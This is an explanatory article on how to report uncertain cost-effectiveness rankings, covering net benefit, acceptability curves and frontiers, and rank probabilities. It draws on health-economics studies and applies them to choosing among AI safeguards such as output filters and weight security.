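# Reporting uncertain rankings of AI safeguards: probability of being best, acceptability curves and their alternatives

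## How safeguards are ranked by cost-effectiveness, and where uncertainty enters

Cost-effectiveness analysis compares ways of spending money by their costs and what they achieve. *Analysis of uncertainty in health care cost-effectiveness studies* (O'Brien and Briggs, 2002) describes its most prominent and formal use as being in health care, where public payers decide which new medicines to reimburse. The same arithmetic applies to AI safeguards, the measures that lower the chance or size of harm from an AI system. A developer may have to choose between filtering a model's answers and better protecting the model against theft, and a regulator may want to know which to require first.

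The costs and effects used to rank safeguards are estimates, and for AI they are rough. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, attribute this partly to a lack of historical data and partly to the way developers build current systems, by fitting them to data without specifying their internal logic. Because the estimates are uncertain, so is the ranking. Health economists have disagreed since 1994 about how to present this uncertainty to decision-makers, though they all work with the same few quantities.

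### Ratios and the threshold

A cost-effectiveness ratio is cost divided by effect. *Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Barr, Guggenbickler and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical treatment that adds $7,980.19 to the cost of care and 0.02293 years, about eight days, to a patient's life. Its ratio is roughly $348,000 per year of life gained. This is a rate, like a price per kilogram, so it doesn't mean that anyone pays $348,000 or gains a full year.

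Most analyses use the incremental ratio, ΔC/ΔE, where ΔC is the difference in cost between two options and ΔE is the difference in effect. *A Health Opportunity Cost Threshold for Cost Effectiveness Analysis in the US* (2020) defines the ratio against the next best available treatment. If an expensive option is compared with doing nothing instead, the ratio counts everything it achieves, including what a cheaper option would have achieved.

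*Thinking outside the box* (Briggs, O'Brien and Blackhouse, 2002) uses a Canadian heart trial to compare an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart back into rhythm, with the drug amiodarone. The device cost C$87,715 per patient and the drug C$38,600. Life expectancy was 4.58 years with the device and 4.35 with the drug. The device therefore cost C$49,115 more for an extra 0.23 years of life, an incremental ratio of C$213,543 per year of life gained.

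Whether that is good value depends on the threshold, λ, which is the most a decision maker will pay for one unit of effect. At a λ of C$100,000 per year of life, a health system would turn the defibrillator down. The threshold reflects the other uses of the money, since funds spent on treatments of little benefit cannot go to treatments of greater benefit. O'Brien and Briggs concede that nobody knows the right value of λ, but add that every decision sets one, explicitly or implicitly. For example, a developer that accepts one safeguard at $5 million per death averted and refuses another at $15 million has implicitly set its λ between the two.

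Some comparisons need no threshold. If one option is both cheaper and more effective, it dominates the other, and *Handling Uncertainty* (Briggs 1995) treats the choice as clear. Analysts need the ratio when the more effective option also costs more. They usually plot these comparisons on the cost-effectiveness plane, a chart with the difference in effect on the horizontal axis, the difference in cost on the vertical axis, and the comparator at the origin. A new option in the lower right is more effective and cheaper, one in the upper left is less effective and more expensive, and most new treatments fall in the upper right, more effective and more expensive.

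### Net benefit

The decision rule is to accept a more effective, more expensive option if ΔC/ΔE is below λ. Multiplying both sides by ΔE and rearranging gives the equivalent rule that λ × ΔE − ΔC, the incremental net benefit, must be greater than zero. For a single option measured against doing nothing, net benefit is its effect multiplied by λ, minus its cost. At a λ of $350,000, the extra days of life in Barr and colleagues' example are worth $8,025.50, and the net benefit is about $45.

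Stinnett and Mullahy's *Net Health Benefits* (1998) sets out this approach in full, in units of health. Multiplying by λ converts the result to money, which is more convenient for safeguards. Hounton and Newlands's *Applying the Net-Benefit Framework for Analyzing and Presenting Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (2012) uses the money version to assess a programme in Burkina Faso that encouraged women to give birth in health facilities. The programme cost an extra 3,534 West African francs and raised the share of births in facilities by 12.4 percentage points, a ratio of 28,430 francs per additional facility birth. Its net benefit was −1,670 francs at a λ of 15,000 francs, −426 at 25,000 and about +816 at 35,000. Net benefit becomes positive when λ exceeds the ratio, so the two forms of the rule agree.

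Net benefit has two practical advantages over ratios here. First, the incremental net benefit of one option over another is the difference between their net benefits, so an analyst can compute one number for each option and compare any number of options. Second, the decision rule for net benefit never changes direction, while the rule for ratios reverses when an option is cheaper and less effective than its comparator. In that case ΔE is negative, and multiplying an inequality by a negative number flips it. O'Brien and Briggs point out that the decision maker should then accept the option only if the ratio is above λ, since the ratio now measures the money saved for each unit of effect given up.

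### Why a ratio is hard to put an interval around

An estimate normally comes with an interval that expresses its precision. In the defibrillator trial, the 95% confidence interval for the extra years of life was −0.12 to 0.57, so the data did not exclude the possibility that the device shortened lives. This causes a problem for the cost-effectiveness ratio, which divides by the extra years (ΔE). If the cost difference is positive, the ratio rises without limit as ΔE falls towards zero, but when ΔE is just below zero, the ratio is a very large negative number.

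Briggs and colleagues computed the interval by Fieller's method, a standard technique for ratios that assumes costs and effects follow a joint normal distribution. The lower limit was C$86,800 and the upper limit was −C$408,000, so the interval contains every ratio above C$86,800 and every ratio below −C$408,000. Resampling the patients' data a thousand times gave similar limits, C$88,200 and −C$491,000, so the normality assumption is not the cause of this unusual interval.

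Readers who treat such an interval as an ordinary range of numbers will misread it. Barr and colleagues' ratio of $348,024 has a reported interval of −372,322 to 102,390, which appears not to contain it. *Economic evaluation of the NET intervention versus guideline dissemination*, which covers a trial of a programme to improve hospital care of mild head injury, also reports point estimates that seem to lie outside their limits for several outcomes. The apparent contradiction disappears on the cost-effectiveness plane, where the limits are two lines through the origin and the estimate lies in the wedge between them.

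Negative ratios cause a second difficulty. A ratio is negative if the option is better and cheaper, but also if it is worse and more expensive. The reader's guide *Economic evaluation* (2022) warns against assuming that a negative ratio is good news, because the ratio alone does not show which of its two parts is negative. Even among options that are all better and cheaper, the size of the ratio does not show which is best. In an example from Briggs and colleagues, option A gains one year of life and saves $2,000, B gains two years and saves $2,000, and C gains two years and saves $1,000. Their ratios are −2,000, −1,000 and −500. B is plainly the best, but its ratio falls between the other two.

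Net benefit avoids both problems, because it contains no division. Its variance has a simple formula:

var(NB) = λ² × var(ΔE) + var(ΔC) − 2λ × cov(ΔE, ΔC)

Net benefit also follows a normal distribution when the sample is large enough. For the defibrillator, the whole 95% interval for net benefit lies below zero at any λ below C$86,800. At every higher λ the interval includes zero, so the trial data don't show whether the device is worth its cost. The analyst must name a λ or show the result over a range of them, which seems reasonable because the decision maker needs a λ anyway. In *Economic evaluation under ambiguity and structural uncertainties*, the economist Brendon Andrews finds that giving regulators ratios instead of net benefits may itself lead them into errors when the size of the benefits and costs is ambiguous.

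### Probabilistic sensitivity analysis

The defibrillator study had 430 patients whose costs and survival the analysts could resample. An analyst of AI safeguards seldom has anything of the kind, and has to rely on a model that combines many separate estimates: how often attackers try to steal a system, how often they succeed, what they could do with it, what the safeguard costs to run. Probabilistic sensitivity analysis carries the uncertainty in those inputs through to the results. It works in this way:

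1. The analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution in place of a single value. The yearly chance of a theft, for instance, might range from 1% to 20%, with the lower values more likely.
2. A computer samples one value from each distribution. Inputs that tend to rise and fall together have to be sampled together.
3. The model runs with those values once for every option, including the option of adding no safeguard.
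4. The computer stores the cost and the effect of each option. The sampled values and these results together make up one draw.
5. The computer repeats steps 2 to 4, usually thousands of times.

The output is a table with one row per draw and a cost and an effect for every option. Averaging the columns gives the expected costs and effects, which are used to calculate the point estimates. The spread across rows shows the uncertainty. *Handling Uncertainty in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Sendi, Matter-Walstra and Schwenkglenks, 2021) reports a model of the breast cancer drug palbociclib, run this way with 10,000 draws. On average, the drug added 1.14 quality-adjusted life years and 342,440 Swiss francs in costs, or about 300,000 francs per quality-adjusted life year gained.

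The method has been routine in health care for two decades. *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis for NICE technology assessment* (Claxton, Sculpher, McCabe and colleagues, 2005) defended a new rule that every cost-effectiveness model submitted to the National Institute for Clinical Excellence, which advises Britain's health service on which treatments to fund, must include a probabilistic sensitivity analysis. For AI, Touzet and colleagues count Monte Carlo simulation, the general name for this kind of repeated sampling, among the tools that could put numbers on scenarios of harm.

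Differences between draws represent uncertainty, not variation between groups. Among the defibrillator patients, the cost-effectiveness ratio was C$65,195 per year of life for those with at least two of three risk factors and C$916,659 for the rest. That is a known difference between groups, and a hospital can act on it by choosing whom to treat. Two draws that disagree are different estimates of the same situation, and the decision maker does not know which is closer to the truth.

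### Four options and ten draws

A small invented example illustrates the calculations. Its numbers are chosen to make the different measures disagree. All money is in millions of dollars, and λ is 10, meaning that the decision maker will pay up to $10 million per expected death averted.

Ten equally likely draws describe what the decision maker does not know. In eight of them, the ordinary draws, an AI system without added safeguards would cause 4 expected deaths a year. In the other two, the severe draws, it would cause 30. The decision maker can pick one of four options:

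- An output filter, which screens the system's answers and blocks dangerous ones, costs 10 and averts 3 deaths in every draw.
- Weight security protects the model from theft. (The weights are the numbers that training produces; whoever holds them can run the model.) It costs 10 and averts 0.5 deaths in an ordinary draw and 20 in a severe one.
- Account checks, which establish who a customer is before granting access, cost 4 and avert 1.8 deaths in every draw.
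- The last option is to add no safeguard, at no cost and with no effect.

Weight security averts 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.4 deaths on average. The point figures follow directly.

| Option | Cost | Expected deaths averted | Cost per expected death averted | Expected net benefit at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | 10 | 4.4 | 2.27 | 34 |
| Output filter | 10 | 3 | 3.33 | 20 |
| Account checks | 4 | 1.8 | 2.22 | 14 |
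| No added safeguard | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

By cost per death averted, account checks come first, weight security a close second and the filter third. By expected net benefit, weight security comes first, the filter second and account checks third. These two standard point measures rank the safeguards differently even before probabilities are considered.

The rankings by ratio and by net benefit differ because of scale. Sendi and colleagues, citing earlier work by Fenwick and Briggs, note that a ratio omits the size of a programme. Account checks have the lowest cost per death averted, but they avert few deaths. Moving from account checks to weight security costs 6 more and averts 2.6 more deaths, which are worth 26 at a λ of 10, for a net gain of 20. If a developer could buy account checks two and a half times over, spending 10 on them would avert 4.5 deaths, slightly more than weight security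 does, and ranking by ratio would be right. But a company checks its customers' accounts only once. Net benefit is the better guide when options exclude one another or cannot be scaled up.

Incremental ratios, properly used, lead to the same first choice as net benefit. Weight security averts more expected deaths than the filter for the same money, so the filter is excluded. Account checks cost 2.22 per death averted compared with doing nothing, and moving from account checks to weight security costs 6/2.6, or 2.31, per additional death averted. A decision maker with a λ below 2.22 should buy nothing, one with a λ between 2.22 and 2.31 should buy account checks, and one with a higher λ should buy weight security. A league table of ratios is misleading when each ratio is taken against doing nothing.

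The draws also show how the point figures depend on the treatment of uncertainty. An analyst who ran the model once, with the most likely inputs, would see only an ordinary draw. Weight security would then cost 20 per death averted, nearly nine times its figure in the table, and its net benefit would be −5, worse than doing nothing. Calculating a ratio in every draw and averaging the ten is also misleading. For weight security, eight of the ratios are 20 and two are 0.5, so their mean is 16.1, while the correct figure is 2.27. The safe method is to average costs and effects across the draws before dividing. Andrews makes the general point that a weighted mean of ratios from rival models will not reliably lead to the choice that serves the decision maker best.

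Negative ratios cause trouble here too. Compared with account checks, weight security costs 6 more and averts 1.3 fewer deaths in each ordinary draw, a ratio of −4.6. In a severe draw it averts 18.2 more, a ratio of 0.33. Sorting the ten ratios from low to high therefore puts the eight draws in which weight security is worse and more expensive ahead of the two in which it is good value. Reversing the comparison does not help, because the ratio in an ordinary draw is still −4.6 even though account checks are better and cheaper. The filter costs the same as weight security, so the ratio between them is zero in all ten draws, although weight security averts 2.5 fewer deaths in eight of them and 17 more in the other two.

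Net benefit distinguishes these cases. For weight security it is −5 in each ordinary draw and 190 in each severe one, with a mean of 34 and a standard deviation of 78. For the filter it is 20 in every draw. A table of expected net benefits gives the means, 34 and 20, but omits the standard deviation of 78, and how much this omission matters to a decision maker is debatable. Sendi and colleagues recall the view that someone indifferent to risk should choose by expected costs and effects alone, so displaying uncertainty would not change the choice. They answer that real decision makers have fixed budgets they must not exceed and targets they must not miss. *Model Parameter Estimation and Uncertainty* (2012), a task force report from two professional societies in health economics and medical decision making, states that a model's value lies partly in its point estimate and partly in responsible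 reporting of the uncertainty around it.

In AI, decision makers would get the point figures and their uncertainty mainly from risk models and safety cases. A risk model estimates the likelihood and size of a harm by tracing the steps that lead to it, so it could supply the numbers of deaths in the table. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Touzet and colleagues want risk models to inform safety cases without being replaced by them.

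There are four competing positions on what either document should say about an uncertain ranking of safeguards. One is to report the probability that each option is the best, often as an acceptability curve, which plots that probability against λ. Another is to report the probability of every rank, which also shows how often an option comes second or last. Those most concerned with the consequences of a mistake would report expected loss, the average net benefit that a decision maker gives up by choosing an option that is not the best in every draw. Others would publish no ranking at all, because they consider present estimates of AI risk too weak to support one.

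## The case for reporting the probability that each safeguard is best

Reporting the probability that an option is the best goes back to 1994, when many analysts paid little attention to uncertainty. Al's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating health care technologies* (2001), cites a review of 93 economic evaluations from 1992, of which 24% ignored uncertainty and another 38% examined it too narrowly. A confidence interval around the cost-effectiveness ratio is unreliable when the difference in effect may be zero, so *Costs, effects and C/E-ratios alongside a clinical trial* (1994), by the economist Ben van Hout, Al and two other colleagues, replaced the interval with a curve.

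### From a cloud of points to a curve

Al's thesis reprints the 1994 paper, whose example is a small trial of anakinra, a drug for sepsis syndrome. Sepsis syndrome is a reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure and death. Twenty-five patients received a high dose and 25 a placebo. Survival after 28 days was 28 percentage points higher with anakinra. Hospital care cost 1,380 guilders more per patient, not counting the drug, which had no price yet. The ratio of extra cost to extra survival was 4,928 guilders per life saved, but with so few patients it was hard to know how far to trust it.

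Van Hout and colleagues treated the differences in average cost and average survival as uncertain, with a joint normal distribution. On the cost-effectiveness plane, this distribution forms a cloud that is densest at the trial's estimate. They drew a straight line through the origin, with a slope equal to the most a payer would spend to save one life. Anakinra is good value at every point below the line, so the share of the cloud below the line is the probability that the drug is acceptable at that limit. Raising the limit turns the line anticlockwise, and plotting the share against the limit gives the acceptability curve.

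Three parts of the cloud behave differently as the line turns:

- Anakinra saves both lives and money in 39.7% of the cloud. These points are below the line at every limit.
- It saves lives at extra cost in 59.2% of the cloud. These points fall below the line one after another as the limit rises.
- It saves money but loses lives in 0.7% of the cloud. These points start below the line and end above it, because a payer who values lives highly will not accept the saving.

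The remaining 0.4%, where anakinra costs more and saves fewer lives, never counts towards the curve. The curve therefore starts at about 40%, passes 95% at a limit of roughly 42,000 guilders and levels off near 99%. The result is less clear when success is measured by how many patients leave hospital alive. Anakinra costs more and does worse on that measure in 13.8% of the cloud, so the curve never reaches 95%.

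Most analysts now simulate the points and count them. *Using and interpreting cost-effectiveness acceptability curves* (Fenwick, Marshall and colleagues, 2006) does this for a trial of 4,060 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Some patients received drugs to restore a normal rhythm, and others received drugs that only control the heart rate. Rate control cost $5,077 less per patient. Patients on it lived 0.08 years longer on average, but the interval around that gain ran from −0.1 to 0.24 years, so rate control might have shortened lives compared with rhythm control.

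The analysts resampled the patients' records 10,000 times and calculated the differences in mean cost and mean survival each time. They counted the resamples in which rate control was better value at each λ. At a λ of zero only cost matters, and rate control saved money in every resample, so the curve starts at 100%. At $50,000 per year of life, rate control lost enough survival in a few resamples to outweigh its savings, so the share fell to 99.94%, and at $100,000 it was 99.42%. As λ grows without limit, only survival matters, and the share tends to 98.3%.

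A point is below the line exactly when the incremental net benefit is positive. The curve for two options therefore gives the probability that one has a higher net benefit than the other, and an analyst can calculate it from a table of draws without plotting anything.

### Errors about the shape of the curve

Neither of these curves has the S shape, rising from 0 to 1, that textbooks usually show. That shape is correct only when the new option is certain to cost more and do more good. In *Cost-effectiveness acceptability curves*, Fenwick, O'Brien and Briggs (2004) trace four common errors to the textbook picture.

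Each curve starts at the probability that the option saves money and tends to the probability that it is the more effective one. Readers are mistaken if they assume that every curve starts at 0, tends to 1 or always rises. The curve falls when the option saves money at some risk to health, as in the atrial fibrillation trial, and it can rise and then fall. In one of the paper's 13 invented scenarios, the curve starts at 79%, climbs and then falls to 89%. In another, where the new treatment is as likely to be better as worse on both cost and effect, the curve is flat at 50%.

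The fourth error is to treat the curve as a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a quantity is below each possible value. A reader might then take the point where the curve reaches 50% as the median ratio, and the points where it reaches 2.5% and 97.5% as the ends of an interval. This works only in the textbook case. In other cases the curve may never reach those heights, or may cross one of them twice.

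Fenwick, O'Brien and Briggs also point out that the curve does not show the probability that one option dominates another, because no value of λ isolates the part of the cloud where the first is both cheaper and more effective. They recommend reporting this probability separately. In the invented example, account checks dominate weight security in every ordinary draw, and ordinary draws make up 80% of the total. A decision maker would probably want to know this whatever the value of λ.

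### What kind of probability it is

Most people read the vertical axis as the probability that an option is cost-effective, given the data. This reading depends on a Bayesian view of probability. Frequentists treat the true costs and effects as fixed numbers and assign probabilities only to data. A p-value, for instance, is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if a given hypothesis were true. Bayesians use probability to describe incomplete knowledge, so they can say that there is an 80% chance that one safeguard is better than another. To do this, they must start with a prior distribution, which expresses what they believed before they saw the data. Fenwick, O'Brien and Briggs conclude that the usual reading of the curve is valid only after a Bayesian analysis, although the prior may be vague.

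A frequentist can still use the curve, because one minus its height at each λ is the one-sided p-value of a test for positive incremental net benefit. At very high λ, this becomes the p-value for the difference in effect, which allows a check on the atrial fibrillation figures. The trial reported a two-sided p-value of 0.10 for survival, or 0.05 one-sided, which suggests that the curve should level off nearer 95% than 98.3%. Fenwick, Marshall and colleagues also place about 5% of the resamples in the region where rate control saves money but shortens lives, although a limit of 98.3% would allow only 1.7% there. Rate control is the safe choice on either figure, but the paper may understate the chance that it is the wrong one.

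Risk models for AI are already Bayesian, because analysts choose many of the input distributions by judgement. In the invented example, the 80% and 20% follow from the assumption that two draws in ten are severe, so someone who rejects that assumption has no reason to accept the probabilities.

The probability is also always relative to the alternatives. *A guide to cost-effectiveness acceptability curves* (Fenwick and Byford, 2005) uses the example of a psychological treatment for people with schizophrenia who misuse drugs or alcohol. The treatment saved money in 693 of 1,000 resamples. Its probability of being cost-effective was 70% at £20 per point on a scale of daily functioning, and 90% at £655 per point. The 70% refers to the treatment's extra cost and benefit compared with routine care, not to the chance that the treatment itself costs less than £20 per point.

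### Several options and the frontier

Comparing each safeguard with doing nothing gives each its own curve, but these curves cannot be used to choose among the safeguards. At a λ of 10, the output filter and account checks are each better than nothing in all ten draws, a probability of 100%, while weight security is better than nothing in two, a probability of 20%. These figures show that the filter and account checks are worth having, but not which of the two is better or whether weight security might beat both.

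The remedy is to compare all the options within each draw. Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2001), in *Representing uncertainty*, explain how to use the curves for several options and add a frontier, which they consider more relevant to decisions. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Fix a value of λ.
2. In each draw, calculate the net benefit of every option and note which is highest.
3. Count the draws in which each option comes first and divide by the total number of draws. These shares are the probabilities of being best, and they add up to 100%.
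4. Repeat for other values of λ and join each option's shares into a curve.
5. At each λ, average each option's net benefit over all the draws. Find the option with the highest average and mark the point on its curve. The marked points form the acceptability frontier.

Step 2 finds the winner in each draw and ignores the margin, while step 5 averages the net benefits, so a large win in a few draws can outweigh many small losses. The frontier therefore follows the option with the highest expected net benefit, and its height is the probability that this option is the best one.

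With two options, the one more likely to be best usually also has the higher expected net benefit. If the difference in net benefit has a symmetric distribution, its mean and median are equal, so the option that is better on average is also better more than half the time. This can fail when the distribution is skewed. Safeguards against rare, severe harms are likely to have skewed benefits, because they achieve little in most draws and a great deal in a few.

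### The curve for the four safeguards

The invented example is skewed in this way. At a λ of 10, the filter has the highest net benefit in the eight ordinary draws, and weight security has the highest by a wide margin in the two severe ones. The filter's probability of being best is therefore 80% and weight security's is 20%. Repeating the count at other values of λ gives the whole set of curves.

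| λ ($ million per expected death averted) | No added safeguard | Account checks | Output filter | Weight security | Highest expected net benefit | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | No added safeguard | 100% |
| 0.5 to 2.22 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% | No added safeguard | 80% |
| 2.22 to 2.31 | 0% | 80% | 0% | 20% | Account checks | 80% |
| 2.31 to 5 | 0% | 80% | 0% | 20% | Weight security | 20% |
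| Above 5 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% | Weight security | 20% |

Weight security has the simplest curve. In a severe draw it averts 20 deaths at a cost of 10, so it is the best option whenever λ exceeds 0.5. In an ordinary draw it is never the best, because the filter costs the same and averts six times as many deaths. Its probability of being best is therefore 20% at every λ above 0.5.

The other 80% of the probability moves from one option to the next as λ rises. In an ordinary draw, account checks become better than doing nothing once λ exceeds 2.22, their cost per death averted. The filter costs 6 more than account checks and averts 1.2 more deaths, so it becomes better than them once λ exceeds 6/1.2, or 5.

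Account checks have the highest expected net benefit when λ is below 2.31, and weight security does when λ is above it. The frontier therefore moves from the account checks curve to the weight security curve at 2.31, dropping from 80% to 20%, although no option's probability of being best changes there. A decision maker who follows expected net benefit above that value chooses an option that is best in only one draw in five.

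The filter never appears on the frontier, because weight security averts more deaths on average for the same money. But at every λ above 5, the filter is four times as likely as weight security to be the best, so choosing by probability leads to a different safeguard than choosing by expected net benefit. At a λ of 10, a developer who picked the safeguard with the highest curve would get an expected net benefit of 20 instead of 34.

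### Why its supporters would report it

Fenwick, Marshall and colleagues observe that decision makers seldom state their threshold, λ, so the analyst should calculate the probability that each option is best over a range of values. This matters for AI safeguards because a developer and a regulator may disagree about what an averted death is worth, or may be unwilling to name a figure. With the curve, they often don't need to agree on one. In the example, a developer with a λ of 6 and a regulator with a λ of 60 face the same probabilities and the same best choice in expectation, so more debate about λ would change neither. A single net benefit figure cannot show this, because the analyst must fix λ to calculate it.

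This freedom carries a risk, because an analyst who sees the results first can pick the limit at which a favoured option looks safe. Van Hout and colleagues, who invented the curve, therefore preferred to have the relevant limits defined in advance, together with the clinical hypotheses. The same precaution would suit a developer reporting on its own safeguards, which could publish the full curve but commit beforehand to the range of λ on which it will base its conclusions.

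The acceptability curve also avoids intervals around ratios. Sorting the ratios between weight security and account checks puts the draws in the wrong order, but the curve for the same pair simply shows that weight security has a 0% probability of being better when λ is below 0.33 and a 20% probability at any higher value. The negative ratios are not a problem because the analyst only counts the draws in which weight security has the higher net benefit.

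A third argument is that decision makers want to know how likely they are to be making the right choice, and tests of statistical significance do not measure this. In the atrial fibrillation trial, the difference in survival was not significant, so a doctor who looked only at survival would have had little reason to prefer either treatment. Once the savings are included, rate control is very probably better value. In six of the 13 scenarios that Fenwick, O'Brien and Briggs examine, the difference in cost, effect or both is not significant, yet at some values of λ the same option is better in at least 95% of the cloud. Small trials and rough risk models often produce results of this kind, and treating them as uninformative would discard evidence that decision makers could use.

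The most common objection to the curve is that it is a poor guide to action, because it shows how often an option is best but not how much is lost when it isn't. *Limitations of acceptability curves for presenting uncertainty in cost-effectiveness analysis* (2007) notes that very different distributions of cost and effect can produce the same curve. Al (2013), in *Cost-effectiveness acceptability curves revisited*, replies that many of the curve's supposed limitations come from reading it as a decision rule, when it is meant to describe uncertainty. Al thinks it does that best alongside plots of the cost-effectiveness plane and an analysis of the value of further information. Fenwick and Byford likewise warn against using the curve to say whether to implement a treatment.

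Fenwick, O'Brien and Briggs argue that the acceptability curve is useful even if only expected values matter to the choice, because a decision maker must also consider whether to pay for more research. The value of that research depends partly on the chance that the present choice is wrong, which the curve shows.

On this view, a report on the four safeguards at a λ of 10 would state that weight security has the highest expected net benefit but only a 20% probability of being best, while the filter has an 80% probability. A reader would learn that the choice depends on the severe draws and that better evidence about how likely they are could change it, neither of which is clear from the expected net benefits alone. Al's defence is convincing for a report of this kind. It is weaker when an analyst publishes the curve without the expected net benefits, because a reader who sees only the filter's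 80% will naturally take the filter to be the recommended option.

### Guidance and present use

The curve has become a standard part of health economics. *25 Years of the Cost Effectiveness Acceptability Curve* (2019), from the health economics research organisation OHE, reports that the 1994 paper had received close to 1,000 citations and that official methods guidelines in Britain and elsewhere had adopted the curve. The piece marked the anniversary with tributes to van Hout, so praise was to be expected, but the guidelines support its claim about uptake.

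NICE, the institute that advises Britain's health service on new treatments, accepts scatter plots and confidence ellipses when there are only two options, and acceptability curves more generally, in its 2022 manual (last updated on 31 March 2026). Submissions that include the curves should also show and explain the acceptability frontier. NICE also asks for the probability that a treatment is cost-effective at £25,000 to £35,000 per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life weighted by its quality), and for the probability that it is not, particularly when there are more than two alternatives. When there are several options, it suggests presenting expected net health benefit at the same two values. Together, these recommendations come close to what the curve's supporters want.

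Briggs, Weinstein, Fenwick and colleagues were more reserved in their 2012 task force report, *Model parameter estimation and uncertainty analysis*. They recommended acceptability curves but considered the most appropriate way to present uncertainty about a decision to be the expected value of perfect information, which is the most that removing all uncertainty could be worth.

An April 2026 study shows how analysts now use the curve and why NICE asks for the frontier. *Cost-effectiveness of combined veno-arterial extracorporeal membrane oxygenation and Impella support (ECPELLA)* (Boettger, Matetic and colleagues, 2026) models two devices used together to keep blood circulating when the heart fails after a heart attack. Compared with drugs and intensive care alone, the devices add €100,000 to the cost and 0.95 quality-adjusted life years, or about €105,000 per year gained. Across 10,000 draws,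 the devices had a 20% probability of being cost-effective at a threshold of €50,000 per year gained, 59% at €80,000 and 73% at €100,000.

At €100,000, however, the expected net benefit of the devices is −€5,000 per patient, so a payer who follows expected value would refuse them. The study reports a 27% probability of a wrong decision at that threshold, but that figure is correct only for a payer who adopts the devices. For a payer who refuses them, the probability is 73%. A frontier would have shown this, because at €100,000 it would plot the probability that medical treatment is best, which is 27%.

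The study's figures also conflict. The study reports that the devices cost more and did more good in all 10,000 draws, and that the median ratio was about €103,000. If both are true, more than half of the draws had a ratio above €100,000, so the probability of being cost-effective at that threshold must be below 50%, not the reported 73%.

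## The case for reporting the probability of every rank

At a λ of 10, the acceptability curves for account checks and for no added safeguard are both at 0%, because neither option is the best in any draw. The curves therefore don't show that account checks have the higher net benefit of the two in all ten draws. One remedy is to report how often each option takes each rank, from first to last.

### Where rank probabilities come from

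The practice comes from network meta-analysis, a method of comparing many treatments when no single trial has tested them all. *Network meta-analysis explained* (Dias and Caldwell, 2018) introduces the method with people's heights. If Ben is 7 cm taller than Anne and Charles is 10 cm taller than Anne, then Charles is 3 cm taller than Ben, even if nobody has measured them against each other. Similarly, if one trial finds that treatment B lowers a pain score by 2.3 points more than treatment A, and another finds that C lowers it by 4 points more than A, then C beats B by an estimated 1.7 points. The interval around that estimate, which combines the uncertainty of both trials, runs from 0.39 to 3.01 points. The inference holds only if the two trials enrolled comparable patients.

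*Multivariate and network meta-analysis of multiple outcomes and multiple treatments* (Riley, Jackson and colleagues, 2017) applies the method to 28 trials of eight clot-dissolving treatments for heart attack. The trials directly compared only 13 of the 28 possible pairs of treatments, and the network supplies estimates for the rest. A computer then samples thousands of sets of treatment effects from the estimated distributions, ranks the treatments in each set, and counts how often each treatment takes each rank. An analyst can do the same count with net benefit, using the draws from a probabilistic sensitivity analysis as the samples.

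Rücker and Schwarzer (2015), in *Ranking treatments in frequentist network meta-analysis works without resampling methods*, give the formulas. For n options:

- The rank probability P(i, k) is the share of draws in which option i takes rank k.
- The cumulative rank probability F(i, r) = P(i, 1) + … + P(i, r) is the probability that option i is among the top r.
- SUCRA(i) = [F(i, 1) + … + F(i, n − 1)] / (n − 1), the average of the cumulative probabilities. The sum stops at n − 1 because every option is certain to be among the top n.

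SUCRA, the surface under the cumulative ranking curve, equals (n − mean rank) / (n − 1), where n is the number of options. It is 1 for an option that always comes first and 0 for one that always comes last. It is also the average share of its competitors that an option beats. The SUCRA values of all the options average 0.5, so a high value shows only that an option does well against the others on the list.

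Hutton and colleagues' 2015 guideline on reporting network meta-analyses encourages authors to give the probability that each treatment is best, at least second best, at least third best and so on, because this "provides a picture of the uncertainty associated with the rankings" (quoted in Epstein 2019, *Beyond the cost-effectiveness acceptability curve*). Chaimani, Higgins and colleagues (2013) warn in *Graphical Tools for Network Meta-Analysis in STATA* that ranking treatments only by their probability of being best can favour those that researchers know least about. Riley and colleagues illustrate this by adding an imaginary drug, Brexitocin, to the heart attack network. There is no evidence about Brexitocin, so its estimated effect could be almost anything, and it has about a 50% chance of being the most effective treatment and a 50% chance of being the least effective. Someone who saw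 only its chance of being the most effective might think it was a promising drug.

### Seven treatments for varicose veins

Epstein believed that nobody had proposed rank probabilities for economic evaluation before. His example is a model of seven ways to treat severe varicose veins, labelled A to G. A is the standard procedure, B is conservative care without any procedure, and the others are competing procedures. The inputs are stylised but intended to be fairly realistic. He ranked the options by net benefit in every draw, at a λ of £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year. Some rows below do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

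| Option | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth or worse | SUCRA | Place by expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 54% | 33% | 9% | 3% | 1% | 89% | 1 |
| F | 33% | 25% | 6% | 9% | 27% | 66% | 4 |
| C | 4% | 21% | 38% | 23% | 15% | 63% | 2 |
| A | 1% | 11% | 31% | 39% | 19% | 56% | 3 |
| G | 1% | 7% | 11% | 15% | 65% | 31% | 5 |
| B | 7% | 4% | 3% | 5% | 81% | 24% | 7 |
| E | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% | 92% | 21% | 6 |

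Option D has the highest expected net benefit at any λ above £5,857. F cannot have the highest expected net benefit at any λ, because another option dominates it. Yet F comes first in 33% of the draws, and at a λ above £65,000 it is the option most likely to be the best. F looks like the natural second choice on an acceptability curve, but the rank probabilities show that it also comes fifth or worse in more than a quarter of the draws. Epstein suggests that a decision maker might see F as a promising innovation with a good chance of success and a high chance of failure. C comes first in only 4% of the draws, so its acceptability curve is close to zero, but it seldom does badly and has the second-highest expected net benefit.

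Epstein accepts that ranks below the first are irrelevant to a decision maker who will approve only the option with the highest expected net benefit. His argument concerns decision makers who may approve several. A health service can pay for more than one treatment for varicose veins across the population, even though each patient can receive only one. It might fund D and also fund F to learn how well F works. It might publish a list of approved treatments and leave the choice to doctors and patients, or keep several substitutes on the market so that local buyers can bargain over prices. The best option may also become unavailable, for example if its manufacturer withdraws it.

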